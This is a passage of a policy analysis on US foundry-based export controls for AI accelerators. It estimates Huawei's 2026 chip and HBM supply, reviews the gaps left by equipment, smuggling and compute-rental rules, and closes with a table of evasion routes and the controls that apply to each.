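The dies in Huawei's processors come from TSMC and SMIC. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that Huawei shipped processors containing about 2 million dies in 2024 and 2025. If all of these came from the 2.9 million dies that SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC made for Sophgo, about 0.9 million would have been left for 2026. Packaging failures would reduce that number, and any SMIC dies in those processors would increase it. If TSMC made only 2 million, there may be none left. If 75 percent of dies survive packaging, as CSIS reported for the 910C, the remaining TSMC dies would be enough for between zero and 350,000 more processors.

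Most of the dies in 2026 have to come from SMIC. JP Morgan forecast in 2025 that Chinese foundries would supply Huawei with the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 square millimetres, according to 3DTested. That much good silicon would make about 1.4 million of the smaller dies. The other two rows below are based on the capacity estimates, an assumed yield of 35 percent, and a guess that a quarter of SMIC's advanced wafers go to Ascend.

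| Basis for SMIC's output | Good SMIC dies | Processors, including those with TSMC dies |
|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan's forecast | 1.4 million | 0.5 to 0.9 million |
| Nikkei's capacity figure | 2.9 million | 1.1 to 1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis's capacity figure | 8.8 million | 3.3 to 3.7 million |

Memory can be estimated separately. Epoch AI expects Huawei to equip its processors from four sources in 2026:

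- Foreign HBM, either stockpiled before US controls or smuggled in 2025, is enough for 430,000 910Cs.
- HBM from two Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, is enough for 240,000 of the 950DT.
- HBM smuggled in 2026 is enough for another 80,000 of the 950DT, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.
- A slower memory that is probably similar to LPDDR, the kind used in phones, goes into 750,000 of the 950PR.

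The Chinese HBM figure could be too high or too low. In late November 2026, Downing wrote in *China's memory giants have a record year* (2026) that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. But CXMT planned to devote 20 percent of its 2026 DRAM capacity to HBM, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, while Epoch AI assumes about 9 percent. If CXMT carried out that plan at the same yield, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 530,000 processors, and the memory from all four sources would equip between 1.3 and 1.8 million.

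If SemiAnalysis is right about SMIC's capacity, Huawei clearly runs out of memory before dies. By Nikkei's figure, it runs out of both at about the same point, and by JP Morgan's, it runs out of dies first. JP Morgan's forecast looks low if Huawei ships 1.5 million processors, but that number is also an estimate.

HBM is the tighter limit for processors that need it, because Huawei probably has enough for only about 750,000 of them. The 950PR avoids this limit by using slower memory, but each one still takes two dies from SMIC. It suits the first stage of answering a prompt, when the chip processes the whole input at once, but is less suitable for generating the answer, which requires repeatedly rereading the model from memory.

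Because HBM is scarce, another company like Sophgo would be less valuable to Huawei now than Sophgo was in 2024, when Huawei had foreign HBM to package with TSMC's dies. Huawei couldn't use most of another 2 million dies until it got more HBM, although they could free some of SMIC's lines for other chips. The dies would become more valuable as Chinese HBM production grows, so BIS shouldn't relax the foundry checks just because of the current shortage.

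### Controls on equipment and memory

How far Chinese chip production can grow depends mainly on US, Dutch and Japanese restrictions on chipmaking equipment, rather than on rules about foundries' customers. The most important restriction covers ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Without these machines, SMIC has to expose a layer several times with older ones, which is slower and creates more chances for defects.

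SMIC can still make progress this way. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that SMIC had packed its transistors more densely. But in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reports that it still lagged well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. It expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, which would keep SMIC at about the 5-nanometre level until the end of the decade.

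The equipment controls have gaps. SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025 that China could still buy the NXT:1980, an older ASML machine that can make 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands sometimes matched new US controls six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. But SMIC's idle machines show that a control can work without covering everything. If SMIC lacks one necessary tool, the others are of little use until it finds a replacement.

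Memory controls had a similar timing problem. BIS announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks per processor, that is enough for 875,000 910Cs, more than Huawei's output in 2025. The November 2026 foundry rule took effect three days after BIS released it, so Chinese designers had much less time to stockpile dies.

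CXMT can make up for the lost imports only gradually. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects it to be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied entirely on Chinese HBM, its computing output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Controls on the machines that turn ordinary memory into HBM would slow the growth of CXMT's HBM production, but they would have to cover packaging companies as well as CXMT, since CXMT can outsource the stacking.

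For the next few years, Chinese production will be small compared with Nvidia's, but it will still leave hundreds of thousands of accelerators outside the foundry rules. A government that wanted to verify a limit on AI training could hardly ignore that many.

### Do tighter foundry rules help SMIC?

If TSMC turns away Chinese designers, some will take their orders to SMIC, which would then have more money to invest and learn more about making advanced chips. A strict foundry rule could therefore weaken Chinese chip design now but leave China with a stronger foundry later. Huawei's history supports this argument, because SMIC was making a 7-nanometre phone processor for Huawei within three years of Huawei losing access to TSMC.

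SMIC's results before November 2026 are consistent with the argument, but they don't show that foundry rules were the main cause. Its revenue from China rose 22 percent in the second quarter, and Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) reports that Zhao attributed this to demand for AI-related chips, orders returning from abroad and a shift towards local manufacturing. SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its capacity and raising its prices. However, Zhao said the surge came mostly from chips other than CPUs and GPUs, such as power-management parts and components for optical links.

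SMIC's third quarter was another record, with revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8 percent of it from China. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who think the move to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them. State media have an interest in making US controls look futile. But if the observers are right, the United States loses little by enforcing the foundry rule, because Chinese designers would be moving to SMIC anyway.

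Beijing is also pushing them in that direction. Tom's Hardware reports that the government wants Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's silicon wafers this year. Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June planned to spend 46 percent of their accelerator budgets on local chips over the next 12 months, up from 30 percent.

Investors seem to have concluded that the November rule would hurt Chinese chip designers. 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, reports that shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20 percent on 19 November and those of MetaX, another designer, nearly 15 percent. Biren, which also designs AI chips, fell almost 25 percent six days later. Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips abroad, which should have increased demand for domestic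 accelerators, but investors apparently worried more about who would manufacture them.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described that capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. A designer that loses access to TSMC has to redo its layout for SMIC's process and then compete with Huawei for wafers.

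The competition could even reduce Huawei's output for a while. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that TSMC was indirectly helping Huawei by making phone processors for Oppo and Xiaomi, because SMIC could then use more of its advanced lines for AI chips. If the November rule sent SMIC orders for 10 million phone processors, each the size of the Huawei one above, they would take about 31,000 wafers at a 70 percent yield. Those wafers could otherwise supply dies for about 760,000 Ascend 950s, before packaging losses. If BIS grants licences for phone chips, as an industry insider expects, most of those orders will stay with TSMC.

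The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Orders placed in late November can't yet have produced finished wafers at SMIC, so we have no direct evidence of how much business has moved. SMIC gains revenue and practice from additional advanced orders, but it lacks equipment and already has more demand than it can meet. Extra customers will mostly raise SMIC's prices and displace other customers if the equipment controls hold, but if the controls fail, SMIC will have both the tools to expand and the customers to pay for them.

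The argument is strongest against applying the rule to harmless chips. When a television processor moves from TSMC to SMIC, China loses no AI computing power, but SMIC gains a customer for its older advanced lines. An exemption for small chips would reduce that benefit to SMIC without helping Chinese AI companies much. For accelerators, denying access to TSMC seems worthwhile even if SMIC gains business, because the chips SMIC can make instead are fewer and weaker.

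### Chips already made or sold

A foundry can check a chip only before it is made or shipped, so it cannot check the millions of accelerators already in data centres. Many of these have no governance circuitry beyond what their designers chose to include. Existing accelerators' share of the world's computing power will shrink quickly if production keeps growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about four times as much computing power in 2028 as in 2026.

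Even a small share of AI chips could be enough to train a frontier model, which Barnett notes may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs. The higher number is less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Barnett thinks that wide dispersal of AI chips may be irreversible. Export rules still apply if an owner sends a controlled chip to another country, but finding missing chips requires records, inspections or software that reports their location.

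Foundry checks cannot stop smugglers from diverting new chips either. Nvidia is an approved designer, so its accelerators pass the checks, and a distributor can divert them afterwards. The November rule therefore requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes some US-headquartered recipients, subject to monthly reports, according to National Law Review. BIS must therefore review the buyer before the sale, but the buyer can still lie. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can verify what happens to a chip after sale but provide no way to do so.

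If foundries had to require governance circuitry, a smuggler would need to disable it or find a buyer willing to take a chip that had been reported missing. This would make diversion harder, but somebody would still have to run the checks and investigate the missing chips.

Packagers could also help stop one kind of memory smuggling. SemiAnalysis says that two Asian companies supplied China with non-functional chips with HBM attached, apparently so that buyers could recover the memory. Export rules for finished chips might not catch such a product, because the chip does little or nothing. The packager would see a cheap or useless die surrounded by expensive memory, which should make it suspicious.

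### Renting the computing power

A Chinese company that can't buy an accelerator may be able to rent time on one abroad. The foundry has no role in this, since the chip can be a properly licensed Nvidia GPU that never leaves Malaysia. A location check wouldn't help either, because the chip is where it is allowed to be.

The November rule deals with rental through a new provision, section 744.24. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. The threshold applies to the combined TPP of the chips at one data centre or at several linked ones. National Law Review calculates how much hardware it takes to exceed it:

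| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

A company that stayed just below the threshold could still train a modest model or run an existing one, but it couldn't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If it ran 757 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a fortieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order.

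The company could try renting from several providers, which Ansari describes as a general weakness of checks that each provider carries out separately. The US rule adds together data centres that are linked digitally as well as physically, so splitting one training run between them should not help. The company could still use unlinked providers to serve many users at once, because the chips running a model for one customer do not need a connection to the chips serving another.

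BIS can also restrict rental through its 2023 control on chips for Chinese companies, which it now interprets as covering data centres whose main user is such a company, with a 50 percent test. This could matter for data centres below 12 million TPP.

The largest remaining gap is data centres in the United States. The new provision covers only foreign ones, so a Chinese company could rent the same chips in Texas without triggering it. Existing foreign arrangements also had 90 days to adjust. Still, the rule may already be having an effect. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gave up a contract to rent Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Indonesia.

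### Older processes and unusual designs

The foundry presumption starts at 16 nanometres for ordinary processes, so a designer could try to build an accelerator on an older process. The chip would still need a licence if its performance put it in 3A090.a, but the foundry would not have to presume that it did. TSMC reportedly limits what Chinese designers can order at 28 and 40 nanometres, which makes this route harder, but other foundries may be less strict.

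Google's 28-nanometre TPU from 2015 has a TPP of 736, so a buyer would need 73 of them to match one B300 on TPP. Each could read 34 gigabytes per second from its external memory, giving all 73 about 2.5 terabytes per second, compared with the B300's 8. The buyer would also have to network the chips and divide the model between them. A modern 28-nanometre design could do better, but it would still take many such chips to match one B300.

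A 14-nanometre chip can be much more powerful. Groq's first accelerator, a 14-nanometre chip, performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 6,000, which is above the main 3A090.a threshold. It has only 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. The presumption covers 14-nanometre chips, but before November 2026 a Chinese designer could have overcome it for a similar chip by relying on the low transistor count. That route is now closed at TSMC and Samsung but remains open at SMIC, which has made 14-nanometre chips since 2019.

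Such a chip also avoids the controls on HBM, because it keeps its data in memory on the die. But that memory is small. Groq's chip holds 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need about 300 chips. This could be practical for a company that mainly wants to run a model quickly and can buy many cheap chips, but it is an expensive way to make up for scarce HBM.

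Software can make weaker hardware more useful. OhmyNews explains that storing each of a model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory bandwidth needed to generate text at the same speed, and that using 4 bits halves it again. That would help a processor like the 950PR, though Nvidia's customers can use the same methods.

Huawei also plans to stack computing dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend with stacked dies in 2030. Stacking large dies is difficult because they are more likely to have defects, and one bad die ruins the stack. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, both dies would be good in about half of two-die stacks of phone processors, but in only about 1 percent of two-die stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Foundry checks abroad do not affect this work, and export rules do not cover much of the equipment for bonding dies.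 To slow this work, governments would have to control more of that equipment.

In the table below, "closes" means a foundry following the rules would refuse the order unless BIS licensed it, or refuse to make the chip without the circuitry. The table marks results that depend on the proposed duty to include the circuitry.

| Route | Effect of foundry enforcement | Other controls that apply |
|---|---|---|
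| Chinese designer openly orders an accelerator from TSMC or Samsung | Closes it | Licences for chips supplied to Chinese companies |
| Buyer switches to another designer's new chip to avoid governance circuitry | Closes it at participating foundries, if the circuitry duty exists | The Chip Security Act, if passed, for exported chips |
| Front company in a trusted country orders for a Chinese buyer | Raises its cost | Entity List and penalties for false statements |
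| Buyer strips HBM from packages with useless dies | Raises its cost if packagers look for it | HBM export controls |
| Designer uses an older process at TSMC | Raises its cost, mainly through TSMC's own limits | Performance thresholds in 3A090.a |
| Smuggler diverts an approved chip after sale | Leaves it open; the circuitry duty would raise its cost | Five-country licence requirement and location checks |
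| Chinese designer uses SMIC or a Huawei-linked plant, on any process | Leaves it open | Equipment and HBM controls |
| Owner keeps using chips made before the rules | Leaves it open | Re-export licences if the chips move abroad |
| Chinese company rents computing power abroad | Leaves it open | 12 million TPP threshold and the 2023 control |
| Chinese company rents computing power in the United States | Leaves it open | None in the November rule |
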